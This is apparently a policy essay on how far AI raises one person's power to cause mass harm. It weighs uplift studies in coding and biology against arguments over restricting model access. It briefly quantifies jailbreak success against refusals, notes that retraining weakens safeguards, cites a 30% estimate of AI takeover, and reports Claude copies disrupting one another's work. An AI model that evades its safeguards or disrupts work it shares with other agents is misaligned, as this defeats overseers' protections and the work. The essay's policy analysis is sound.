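Smallpox fits the common view that destroying is easier than protecting. The priest could spread the disease by meeting only a few people, while health workers had to find everyone who might have caught it. An attacker can also choose one time and place, and can fail many times and still succeed, but defenders have to be ready everywhere. In the eradication campaign, neglecting a single district could undo the work of the countries around it.

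But the comparison often counts different things on each side. Nobody had to design smallpox or build a factory for it, because the virus already existed in nature. Turning it into a weapon took the Soviet Union a large organisation, though that organisation also worked on other diseases. Building an airliner takes thousands of people too, but Lubitz needed only to be at the controls of one. Destruction takes few people mainly when somebody else has already made the dangerous thing and left it within reach. Guarding such things can also take few people, since putting a second person in the cockpit is a much smaller burden than giving 18 million vaccinations.

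Protection can also last after the work that achieved it ends. The smallpox eradication campaign had 150,000 workers at its peak, and the disease killed at least ten times that many people in 1967. Since 1980 almost nobody has had to work to prevent those deaths, except the people guarding the remaining stocks of the virus.

The imbalance is so large for smallpox because the virus copied itself and travelled with its hosts, while somebody had to carry the vaccine to each village and vaccinate each person. The imbalance should be smaller where protection can be copied as easily as the threat. For example, one programmer's fix to a piece of software can reach millions of computers overnight if their owners install it.

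### Headcount and harm

The number of people behind an event is also a poor guide to how many it kills.

| Event | People who meant to do it | Deaths, apart from any attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons programme | About 60,000 by Alibek's estimate | None in war; at least 66 in the Sverdlovsk accident |
| Aum's attack on the Tokyo subway, 1995 | A small circle in a cult of 10,000 or more | 14 |
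| Anthrax letters, 2001 | One, according to the FBI | 5 |
| Germanwings crash, 2015 | One | 149 |
| Yugoslav smallpox outbreak, 1972 | None | 35 |
| Birmingham smallpox outbreak, 1978 | None | 1 |

The deaths in the Soviet row greatly understate the danger, because the programme gave the government the ability to kill vast numbers of people and the government never used it. With that exception, the differences between the rows have more to do with the means people had than with how many people there were.

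Contagion widens these differences. Sarin harms only the people it reaches, and anthrax rarely passes from one person to another, so an attacker who wants more victims has to do more work. People with smallpox infect others without meaning to. In Yugoslavia the priest infected 11 people, who infected an average of 12.8 each, or about 141 in total. The priest and these two groups account for 153 of the 175 cases, so the 141 infected only about 22 more people, or roughly one for every six patients. By then health workers had begun to isolate patients and vaccinate those around them. If each of the 141 had also infected 12.8 people, they would have caused about 1,800 more cases.

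The outcome therefore depended on how soon somebody recognised the disease and how many people were immune, not on how many people started it. Immunity has since fallen, because countries stopped routine vaccination once smallpox was eradicated. In 1998 *Bioterrorism as a public health threat* said that probably no more than 10% to 15% of Americans still had any protection. Several governments have since stockpiled vaccine, but it helps only after somebody has diagnosed the disease.

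The formula for expected attacks in the previous section counted only events above a fixed scale. This leaves out most of the uncertainty about a contagious disease, because outbreaks that begin in nearly the same way can end very differently. Of the 34 times that travellers brought smallpox to Europe between 1959 and 1974, 14 led to no further cases and one led to 174.

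## How much AI has so far raised what one person can do

Nobody in the historical cases had an AI system, so those cases can't show how much AI adds to a person's power. Studies of people at work can show part of this. Most are about programming, where computers record who changed what and when, or biology, where governments and AI companies worry about misuse.

### The people without AI

A measure of AI uplift depends as much on how well people do without AI as on how well they do with it. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested biology novices on eight sets of computer-based tasks. On one set, people with AI averaged 0.413 out of 1, and people with only the internet averaged 0.104. On another, the researchers gave everyone the published paper behind the task, and the people without AI did slightly better, averaging 0.582 against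 0.534. The researchers think the paper explains this result, which would mean that one well-chosen document helped as much as the AI, but they had also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

A fair trial has to give the comparison group the right tools and also assign AI at random, so that the groups differ only by chance. Companies rarely assign AI this way, but researchers can compare the change in an employee's output after she starts using AI with the change in her colleagues' output over the same months. Suppose an engineer inspects 20 bridges a month before she has AI and 30 afterwards, while colleagues without AI go from 20 to 24 because the firm has bought a faster van. Her output rose by a factor of 1.5 and theirs by 1.2, so the estimated effect of AI is a factor of 1.5/1.2, or 1.25. This assumes that without AI she would have improved as much as they did, which would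 be false if, for example, she began working weekends in the same month she started using AI.

Researchers have to use harmless substitute tasks to study harmful projects. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend checking that results on a substitute predict results on similar tasks. As a possible standard, they suggest that the predictions explain more than a quarter of the variation, which would still leave up to three quarters unexplained. They also recommend testing people who have had practice, better tools and more computing time, since a trial of beginners with a plain chatbot may understate what a determined user could do.

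### One engineer and 64 copies of Claude

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used AI to translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) says the original had 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments, and the work took 11 days.

Sumner first spent about three hours with Anthropic's model Claude deciding how to translate common patterns. He tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. About 50 automated workflows did the work, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, and at least two others checked it for faults without seeing the first one's reasoning. Some copies disrupted the others' work until Sumner banned the commands responsible. He spent most of the 11 days reading the output and correcting the workflows when something went wrong.

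Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Counting weekends, that is 1,095 days of work, about a hundred times the 11 days it took with AI. But the year is his guess, and nobody did the work without AI for comparison. The 11 days also exclude later work, which included 11 rounds of security review and repairs to 19 known faults that the translation had introduced. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's ordinary prices, so not every lone programmer could afford it.

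Sumner also works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a version of Claude that was not yet public. There is some outside evidence that the result works. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, runs on Bun, and Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his installed copy. Anthropic says that individual developers there moved ten code packages, each with tens to hundreds of thousands of lines, to new languages in one month.

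Translation suited AI unusually well because the old program showed exactly what the new one should do, and Bun already had automatic tests that made more than a million checks. The tests still missed some faults. In one, a necessary instruction sat inside a debugging check, which Rust leaves out of released programs. Sumner was also an exceptional user, since he had written the first version of Bun alone in a year, before such tools existed. His case is good evidence that AI can replace a small team for an expert whose results a computer can check, but it is little evidence of what AI does for a beginner, or for an expert who doesn't yet know what the finished program should do.

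### From writing code to releasing it

Larger studies find smaller gains. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a one-year goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the code.

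Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. That is 2.09 times as many, but it includes the effect of everything else that changed at the company. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same months, their main estimate was that AI led to 1.46 times as many pull requests. Developers gained about 12% as soon as they started using AI, and the rest of the gain came as they used it more. The later gain is less certain, because productive developers may simply use AI more. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at only about 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the 0.05 level. The researchers argue that these methods understate a gain that grows over time.

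The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. Neither finding shows that the additional code was worth having.

Pull requests at the company tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The reviewers couldn't keep up, so the company turned to automated review. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share of changes the company had to undo did not rise, which is mildly reassuring, though this measure misses faults that take a long time to appear.

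He and colleagues regard the company as a nearly ideal setting because it did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects. AI raised output by 44% in codebases started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. The gain would probably be lower in most companies.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They matched developers who started using AI with similar ones and counted commits, which are saved sets of changes. Tools that finish a line of code raised commits by 40%. The cumulative gain was 140% with agents that work alongside a programmer and 180% with agents that work by themselves.

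Most of this gain did not reach users. According to MIT Sloan, the business school where Demirer teaches, developers started only 50% more projects and made 30% more releases. Quartz (2026) reports 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases for the same research. Lines and commits are different measures, but the release figures are harder to reconcile. In both accounts, releases grew far less than code. Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

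They attribute the loss to human bottlenecks, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and at zero neither could replace the other at all. A standard economic formula shows what 0.25 implies. If both kinds of work matter equally, which is an assumption made here for simplicity, output is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

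where $A$ is the work that AI does and $H$ is the work that people do, and both start at 1. If $A$ rises by 180%, to 2.8, and $H$ stays the same, output rises by 24%. If $A$ became unlimited, output would rise by 26%. Better AI would then add almost nothing until it also took over some of the human work.

Studies of older tools found anything from a moderate gain to a loss. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three randomised trials with 4,867 developers and found that automatic code suggestions increased completed tasks by 26%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers gained more. A 2025 study cited by He and colleagues found that experienced open-source developers worked 19% more slowly with AI. He and colleagues suggest that short studies measure only the early gain and that AI helps less with old, complicated code, and both explanations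 fit their own data.

### Biology at a computer and in a laboratory

Zhang and colleagues tested 57 novices, some of whom worked on a single task for up to 13 hours. Overall, AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares successes with failures rather than with attempts.

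The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken. The comparison favored the novices, who had ample time, while the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use AI.

AI systems alone often did better than novices using them. On a test of molecular biology, novices with AI averaged 0.253, about half the 0.492 that the best model scored alone. The novices may have chosen weaker models, or rejected correct answers because they couldn't judge them. In either case, their lack of skill lowered their scores, and an agent that carried out the whole task would remove some of that handicap. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, novices with AI did better, scoring 0.278 compared with 0.211 for the best model alone.

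Laboratory work gave a different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people with little laboratory experience. In the summer of 2025, they had up to 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without some of the usual safety filters. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks.

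The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting success to about a quarter or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

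Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis, and the range includes 1, which would mean no effect, but other results point the same way. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of people reached the step with AI than without it. With AI, 69% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% without it. A modest gain is therefore more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely for these people, tasks and models.

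The trial also suggests some reasons why the gain was small. The models often gave wrong answers on a task that needed exact genetic sequences, and beginners were unlikely to notice. Two in five people with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching than by reading. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think less of its help, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

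A real project would be harder in some ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, and the participants never had to combine the tasks into one continuous process. But the models tested are now more than a year old, and no comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have been published, so the trial is weak evidence about what current systems add.

It also provides no evidence about experts. Transformer reports that in tests by Google and Anthropic, models generally sped up experts' research but confused novices by flattering them, leaving out detail and judging strategy badly. Most of the biosecurity experts it interviewed worried more about a trained person with AI than about a beginner with AI.

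### Crime, persuasion and research

The evidence on crime includes reported cases but hardly any controlled trials. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a single operator had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money to keep it secret. The case does not show how many organisations the operator could have attacked without AI, and Anthropic is the only source for most of the details.

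*How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 43 experts on online harms such as scams, harassment and violent extremism. They said that AI makes attacks faster and larger and lets less skilled people produce convincing propaganda and faked images. They expected attackers to benefit first and defenders to catch up by using AI to find harmful material and investigate its source. These are informed opinions, not measurements, and most of the researchers work for Google, which has an interest in the question.

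*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The study compared AI with people, not people with and without AI, so it doesn't measure how much AI raises what one person can do. But anyone who can run such a system could use it to hold thousands of these conversations without hiring a canvasser.

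AI agents have so far done less well at research. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are very few, but as in the software studies, the agents could produce the work and people still had to judge whether it was good.

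### Which gains reach the final result

| Source | Compared with | Gain on the task | Gain in the final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumner | His guess of three engineers for a year | About a hundredfold | A working program, with 19 known faults to repair |
| Cui and colleagues | Developers without AI, chosen by lot | 26% more tasks | Not measured |
| He and colleagues | The same developers earlier, and their colleagues | 46% more pull requests | Not measured |
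| Demirer and colleagues | Similar developers | Up to 180% more commits | 30% more releases, no more app use |
| Zhang and colleagues | Novices with the internet | Accuracy up from 5% to over 17% | Not measured |
| Hong and colleagues | Novices with the internet | Perhaps 1.4-fold | None found (5.2% against 6.6%) |

The two biology studies suggest that gains are larger where every step is digital. They tested models from about the same time, and novices gained far more at a computer than in a laboratory. But the studies also differed in their tasks, participants and measures of success, so the difference in gains can't be attributed to the physical work alone.

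Every step of releasing an app is digital, yet most of the gain in writing code was gone by the time of release. Sumner kept much more of his gain, most likely because he could check by computer within hours whether the new program behaved like the old one. Where checking needs a person's judgement, as in code review or research, faster production mostly creates a queue of work to check. In a laboratory, the check can take days, and a beginner may not understand why it failed. AI should therefore add most to digital work that a computer can also check. Much computer crime is like this, because an intruder knows at once whether a break-in has worked.

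The flat figures for app use are weaker evidence about individual power, because people have limited time for apps and a new one mostly takes users from another. Someone who wants a program for their own use doesn't need anyone else to download it. The number of releases is a better guide to what that person can do, though it counts trivial and ambitious programs equally.

Some of the human work is also optional. The software company kept its speed partly by letting people check less, and a careless or malicious person could skip the checks entirely. Skipping them would help that person only where the checks are there to protect other people rather than to make sure that what they are making works. Studies of responsible companies may therefore underestimate how much of the gain an irresponsible person could keep.

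None of these studies could detect the kind of change that matters most in the model of expected attacks, a rise in the share of willing people who have the ability from one in 10,000 to one in ten. The studies measure averages among ordinary people on tasks that some of them could already do. Suppose AI raised the share of people capable of a much harder task from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. A trial the size of Hong's, with 77 people using AI, would have about a 93% chance of recording no successes, and its researchers could not tell that the ability had become ten times as common.

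## The case for restricting access to the most capable AI systems

Trials on ordinary volunteers can miss a tenfold rise in the number of people able to do a very hard task, so the first clear evidence that AI had made mass killing easier might be an attack. People who favour restricting access start from that possibility. Societies mostly handle dangerous people by punishing them after they do harm, which works if the threat deters most of them and everyone else can recover from what the rest do. But a person who means to die in the attack, as the Germanwings co-pilot did, has no punishment to fear, and punishment cannot undo a pandemic. Supporters of restriction therefore argue that if a tool would let many people do harm on that scale, somebody has to limit access to it beforehand.

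### Threats for states, limits for everyone else

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases this argument on the history of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They think powerful states can restrain one another by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. Terrorist groups and small pariah states, which they call rogue actors, are less predictable. They propose nonproliferation for these groups, which means preventing them from getting the dangerous capability, as governments try to do with enriched uranium. In the model of expected attacks, nonproliferation lowers the share of people who are able to attack, while threats and policing lower the share who are willing to.

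They want to limit access to a technology only when it helps attackers more than defenders and the harm could be catastrophic. If it helps attackers more but the harm stays local, they call the matter debatable. If it helps defenders more, they want it to spread widely.

They put AI for biology and for attacks on critical infrastructure in that last group. A pathogen keeps copying itself while researchers look for a treatment. The software in a power grid or a waterworks may go years or decades without security fixes, because the plant can't stop running or the software's maker has closed. A web browser such as Chrome, which gets frequent updates, is easier to defend. The test can have different results for different uses of one AI model, since a model that finds flaws in browsers can also find them in waterworks software. This is a reason to restrict particular uses and users rather than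 ban the whole model.

Hendrycks and colleagues would restrict access to advanced AI chips, model weights and dangerous capabilities. Governments would license chip sales, inspect data centres and have chips report which country they are in. Developers would guard their models' weights well enough to stop terrorists and ideologically motivated employees from stealing them, though probably not the spies of a superpower. They would also filter requests and answers, train models to refuse dangerous requests, and check the identity of customers with a legitimate need for dangerous capabilities, such as virologists. Identity checks also let a company ban someone who keeps trying to get round the safeguards, and make it harder for that person to come back.

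The comparison between chips and uranium weakens over time. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not shrink each year, but AI keeps getting cheaper to run. If the number of chips fell as fast as Epoch AI's 13-fold yearly drop in prices, a capability that takes 10,000 chips this year would take about 770 next year and 60 the year after. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that nonproliferation is not a permanent solution. They want it to give governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment, so its value depends on whether governments do so.

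### How one optimist can decide for everyone

Restricting access can also be justified when nobody means harm, because of what the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the unilateralist's curse. In one of their examples, a team of scientists accidentally creates a strain of HIV that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery might help people prepare defences, or it might help somebody make a weapon. Most of the team think publishing is too risky, but one member disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon become widely known. Everyone on the team means well, but the most optimistic member, who is also the most likely to have overestimated the benefits, decides for the rest.

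Suppose that publishing a certain AI model would do more harm than good, and that each developer able to publish it has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. If $n$ developers judge independently, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

$$1 - 0.9^n$$

If developers decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 10% with one developer, 41% with five and 88% with twenty, even though each developer's own chance stays at 10%. If five developers had to decide by majority vote, the chance of going ahead would be under 1%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg similarly recommend that people in this position give weight to what the others think before acting alone.

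*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that AI developers have no common standard for which models are too dangerous to publish, so one company can freely publish a model that another would withhold. The chance that at least one developer will publish a dangerous model grows with the number of developers, and falling costs let more developers build a model of any given strength. This chance probably grows more slowly than it would if developers judged the danger independently, since they read the same research and are likely to make the same mistakes.

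### Weights that nobody can recall

A mistaken decision matters less if somebody can reverse it, but Özcan and colleagues say open weights come with "no undo button". Licences do little to control what people do with a published model. Meta's licence forbade military use, but its models were allegedly used in Chinese military work. People can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they retrain it for another purpose, and standard tests often miss the change.

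Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels argue for options between fully open and fully closed. They say developers should publish a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks are manageable, and share riskier models under tighter conditions. This is sensible, but evidence gathered before release can't cover retraining methods that people invent afterwards.

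Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international agreement never to publish the weights of a model as capable as an expert virologist. They think publication could be far worse than theft by a rival superpower, because it would also give the model to terrorists, who are much more likely than a superpower to make a biological weapon. It is hard to tell when a model has reached that level. By 2025 several models had outscored expert virologists on written tests, but in a laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices gained little from using models from the summer of that year. An agreement based on test scores would therefore already forbid publishing models that an agreement based on laboratory results might allow.

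Kaufman made the case against publishing in 2023, before these models existed. He expected very good open models within a few years, after which anyone with a good graphics chip could have a virology adviser that would help with harmful requests. His evidence was thin, because it came from a one-hour exercise that his colleagues had run with a retrained model and, as he complained himself, no comparison group working without a model. It saddened him that people might be able to use language models only through a few cautious and heavily regulated organisations, but he saw no other way to avoid widespread destruction unless developers found safeguards that others couldn't easily remove.

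In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, considers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. He estimates that publishing the weights of such models would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with keeping them closed behind good safeguards. Most of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a very bad outcome. He thinks open models of this kind would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic comparable to COVID, which killed around 30 million people, by somewhat more than 0.1%. Even so, he does not conclude that such models should stay closed.

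Multiplying those two figures gives 30,000 deaths, so the other 70,000 must come from the words "somewhat more" and from pandemics worse than COVID. Greenblatt says the estimate is very uncertain and depends on how many slightly competent bioterrorists exist. One reader objected that terrorists already have simple ways to do far more damage but don't use them, while another thought 0.1% was too low.

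If a life is valued at $1 million to $10 million, 100,000 deaths a year cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. Greenblatt doubts that publishing a model's weights adds that much to the economy when people could use the same model through a service. If nothing else were at stake, he would consider publication harmful.

But he is much more worried about AI systems taking control from people. He puts the chance of this at roughly 30%, and the expected share of humanity killed by takeover and other causes at perhaps 20%. Open weights let safety researchers outside AI companies study models in detail, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. He thinks these benefits probably outweigh the deaths.

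This conclusion depends almost entirely on the size of the larger risk. A fifth of eight billion people is 1.6 billion, so a year of open release would offset 100,000 deaths if it lowered that toll by one part in 16,000. For someone who expects a toll a thousand times smaller, the release would have to lower it by one part in 16, and it is hard to believe that any research tool could do that. On Greenblatt's figures, then, people who doubt that machines will take over have more reason than he does to keep the weights closed.

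The benefit to research is also disputed. A reader of his essay found little sign that safety researchers had used DeepSeek's largest open models, and said they mostly worked with much smaller ones. If that is right, developers could publish the small models and keep the largest closed with little loss to research. The reply was that researchers use fairly large models and will probably use larger ones, and that these can come close to the best available.

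Greenblatt does not campaign for publication, which he describes as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain. But he also advises people who share his worries not to campaign against it at this level of capability, partly because open models are popular and the fight would take a lot of effort. He would hold AI companies to their promises, have them remove virology from the training data of open models, and press for companies that sell DNA to check orders and customers. He guesses that removing the data might cut the risk to a half or a third, and that checks on DNA orders could eliminate most of it as long as models can help only amateurs.

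His view changes for stronger models. He thinks publication will probably be harmful once a model can speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half, or can copy itself and survive without human help. He would also lean towards opposing publication of models that greatly accelerate research on new biological weapons. Even then, he isn't sure that campaigning against publication would be worthwhile, since he expects large companies and governments to keep such models closed for their own reasons.

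### Who may use the strongest models

The leading American developers already restrict their strongest models, mainly because of what those models can do in cybersecurity. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its model Astra had reached the Critical level of the company's safety framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines that level as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given a general goal. The company first gave a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber capabilities.

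By late November 2026 OpenAI had a tiered access system called Daybreak. People with no approval get the standard safeguards. The first tier, Daybreak Blue, reduces refusals on several models, but for GPT-6 Astra it does so only if the user's organisation also has the second tier, Daybreak Red. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra always requires Red, and GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires both Red and a separate approval.

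Any adult may apply for Blue. Red is open only to businesses, with a few exceptions. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the intended work, the risk, and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity in general. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval. Users may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and may not pass their access on to customers.

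In June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as the same underlying model with safeguards lifted in some areas. It did the same with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, when, according to TechSpot, only approved cybersecurity and life-sciences organisations could use Mythos.

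The newest pair, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, works in the same way. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes one verification programme for security teams and another for life scientists, but gives no criteria for passing either. The company keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. On one test of scientific work, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. The safeguards therefore seem to have little effect on most scientists, though they would greatly affect someone who works entirely in a restricted field.

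The US government also placed export controls on Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored access for some American organisations after officials approved.

Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* gives selected defenders early access to advanced Gemini models, with priority for bodies such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies. Google checks each organisation's record on security and ethical conduct. An approved organisation may give access only to its own security staff and must track what they do. Each staff member must sign in individually, using a method that protects against stolen passwords.

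All three schemes screen users mainly by the kind of organisation they belong to. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI was moving from restricting what its models do towards verifying who uses them, and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Such programmes can grow quickly. Anthropic's Project Glasswing grew from about 50 organisations to roughly 200, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. The companies also have a financial reason to approve applicants. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue.

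### Limits by request, by person and by volume

A limit on requests works without the developer knowing who is asking, but an attacker can keep rephrasing. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for an earlier model. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of succeeding, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. This calculation exaggerates the danger, because OpenAI also runs separate filters and similar attempts tend to fail together.

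Knowing who is asking makes refusals more effective. If the company closed the account after three attempts and the person couldn't open another, the chance of success would fall to 23%. OpenAI already applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers risky and monitors those users across conversations, which helps against people who split a harmful project into innocent-looking questions.

Checks on people fail when a dangerous person can pass them. Lubitz, the Germanwings co-pilot, would have passed, and so would Ivins, the army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters. Google's scheme also requires organisations to keep tracking their staff after the first check. This is a real improvement, but it depends on somebody both noticing a problem and reporting it, and Lubitz's doctors noticed a problem but didn't report it.

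Limits by volume are the least developed of the three. OpenAI's Daybreak rules sort users and requests but don't limit how many agents an approved user may run. Yet the fear that AI multiplies what one person can do is partly about how many agents that person can run. In the invented plot discussed earlier, AI replaced 45 of the organiser's fifty helpers, which raised his chance of recruiting everyone he still needed undetected to 40%. If a provider let him run only five agents, and each worked at a person's pace round the clock, they could replace 15 helpers. He would still need to recruit 35 people, and his chance of doing so undetected would be about one in 590.

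He could also recruit only the five he needs for physical work and let the agents take three times as long. A cap on agents therefore mostly slows an attacker down. With ten copies of Claude instead of 64, Jarred Sumner might have needed up to about 70 days instead of 11 to translate his program, which is still far less than a year. A delay like that would matter more to an attacker who is hiding from the police than it would to Sumner.

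A cap is useful against fraud, propaganda and mass computer intrusion, where harm grows with the number of conversations or targets. It limits how far someone can use AI in place of accomplices. But it does almost nothing to stop a novice from learning how to do something terrible, because one assistant is enough to teach them. This makes it a poor substitute for refusing dangerous biology requests.

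Counting agents is also the wrong measure, because a user could run fewer agents that think faster or for longer. A cap on total computing would be harder to evade. Either cap would need identity checks, because otherwise a user could open seven accounts with ten agents each. Providers would also have to compare records to catch someone who spread the work across several companies. Large businesses would need exemptions. In practice, the cap would become a threshold above which customers have to explain their use, much as American banks must report cash deposits above $10,000. People split deposits to stay under that threshold, which is itself an offence.

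Unlike the other restrictions, a limit on volume would still partly work after a model's weights are published. Each running copy needs chips, and a person who wants to run a thousand copies usually has to buy or rent the chips. If cloud companies had to identify customers who rent large amounts of computing power, they could apply a rough limit to open models too. This limit would weaken as chips improved and models became cheaper to run.

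### Locked stocks and published genomes

Closed weights resemble the last stocks of smallpox virus, in that a few people guard something that could do great harm if it got out. Guarding it takes little effort compared with repairing the damage. Both arrangements fail if someone loses track of a single copy or vial, as happened with the forgotten smallpox vials found in 2014.

Almost nobody needs smallpox virus for their work, so locking it away deprives few people, whereas many people have good uses for a capable AI model. But a developer can let people use a model without giving them a copy, which no laboratory can do with a virus, so closed weights are a more flexible restriction than a locked freezer. They are also less secure, because a thief can copy a file over a network and leave the original in place. Locking up one company's model also does not stop another company from training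 its own.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, suggests that anyone who thinks the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus obviously shouldn't be published should think twice about publishing the algorithms and parameters of an AI system as capable as a person. A critic replied on a discussion forum that the US National Institutes of Health does publish the smallpox genome, so people who use Bengio's argument have to show either that this is a mistake or that a model is more dangerous than the genome. Another reader responded that publishing the genome was a dangerous mistake.

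Existing practice is weak evidence that publishing the genome was wise, though the critic is right that the answer isn't obvious. When scientists released the genome, making a virus of that family from its sequence was far beyond an ordinary laboratory. By 2018 the horsepox team had done it. Tools developed by other people had made the same information more dangerous, and by then nobody could withdraw it. A developer who judges an open model safe based on the tools available at its release takes the same risk.

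A genome is also harmless until someone turns it into a virus, which takes skill, equipment and purchased DNA. An open model could supply some of the skill but not the DNA. Checks on DNA orders therefore guard against misuse of both the published genome and the published model, which is one reason Greenblatt expects so much from them. Computer attacks have no such checkpoint. A model that can break into a hospital's network needs only chips and an internet connection, so Bengio's comparison understates the danger of publishing one, even though he offered it as a warning.

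## The case against restricting access

Greenblatt guesses that screening DNA orders would remove most of the danger from amateurs with open models. Many opponents of access restrictions want to handle most dangers this way, by restricting the sale of materials rather than access to AI. They also argue that AI strengthens defenders, who far outnumber attackers, and that restricting access would leave the most powerful tools with a few companies and governments.

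### Stopping harm at later steps

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model often can't determine whether a request is harmful, because that depends on facts it doesn't have. Their example is phishing, in which an attacker emails an employee under a false identity to steal a password. The attacker looks through social media profiles, picks a target and writes a persuasive message. Marketing staff do all these things every day. These steps are dangerous only because of what the attacker plans to do, and the model writing the email doesn't have that information. Refusing all such requests would make the model useless for ordinary business letters, but accepting them would help the attacker.

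A model could judge better if it had more information about its users, such as their search histories. Narayanan and Kapoor object that providing this information breaks a basic rule of computer security, which is to give each part of a system access only to what it needs. Providing it would also create a new store of personal data that thieves could target.

Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences at the steps an attacker still has to take after getting help from a model. Against phishing, these defences include filters that scan incoming mail, browsers that block fake websites and training for staff. Security engineers developed them over decades to stop human fraudsters, and they work whether a person or an AI wrote the email. Against biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor would screen purchases of materials and equipment.

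They call this approach resilience, meaning that a society can absorb a shock and limit the damage. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which Hendrycks and colleagues favour, and argue that nonproliferation relies too much on one barrier. An invented example shows why that matters. Suppose closed weights and refusals stop 95% of harmful projects and nothing else stands in the way. One project in 20 gets through, and if the weights leak, all of them do. Suppose instead that each project has to pass four later checks, and each check stops 70% of the projects that reach it. The share that gets through is

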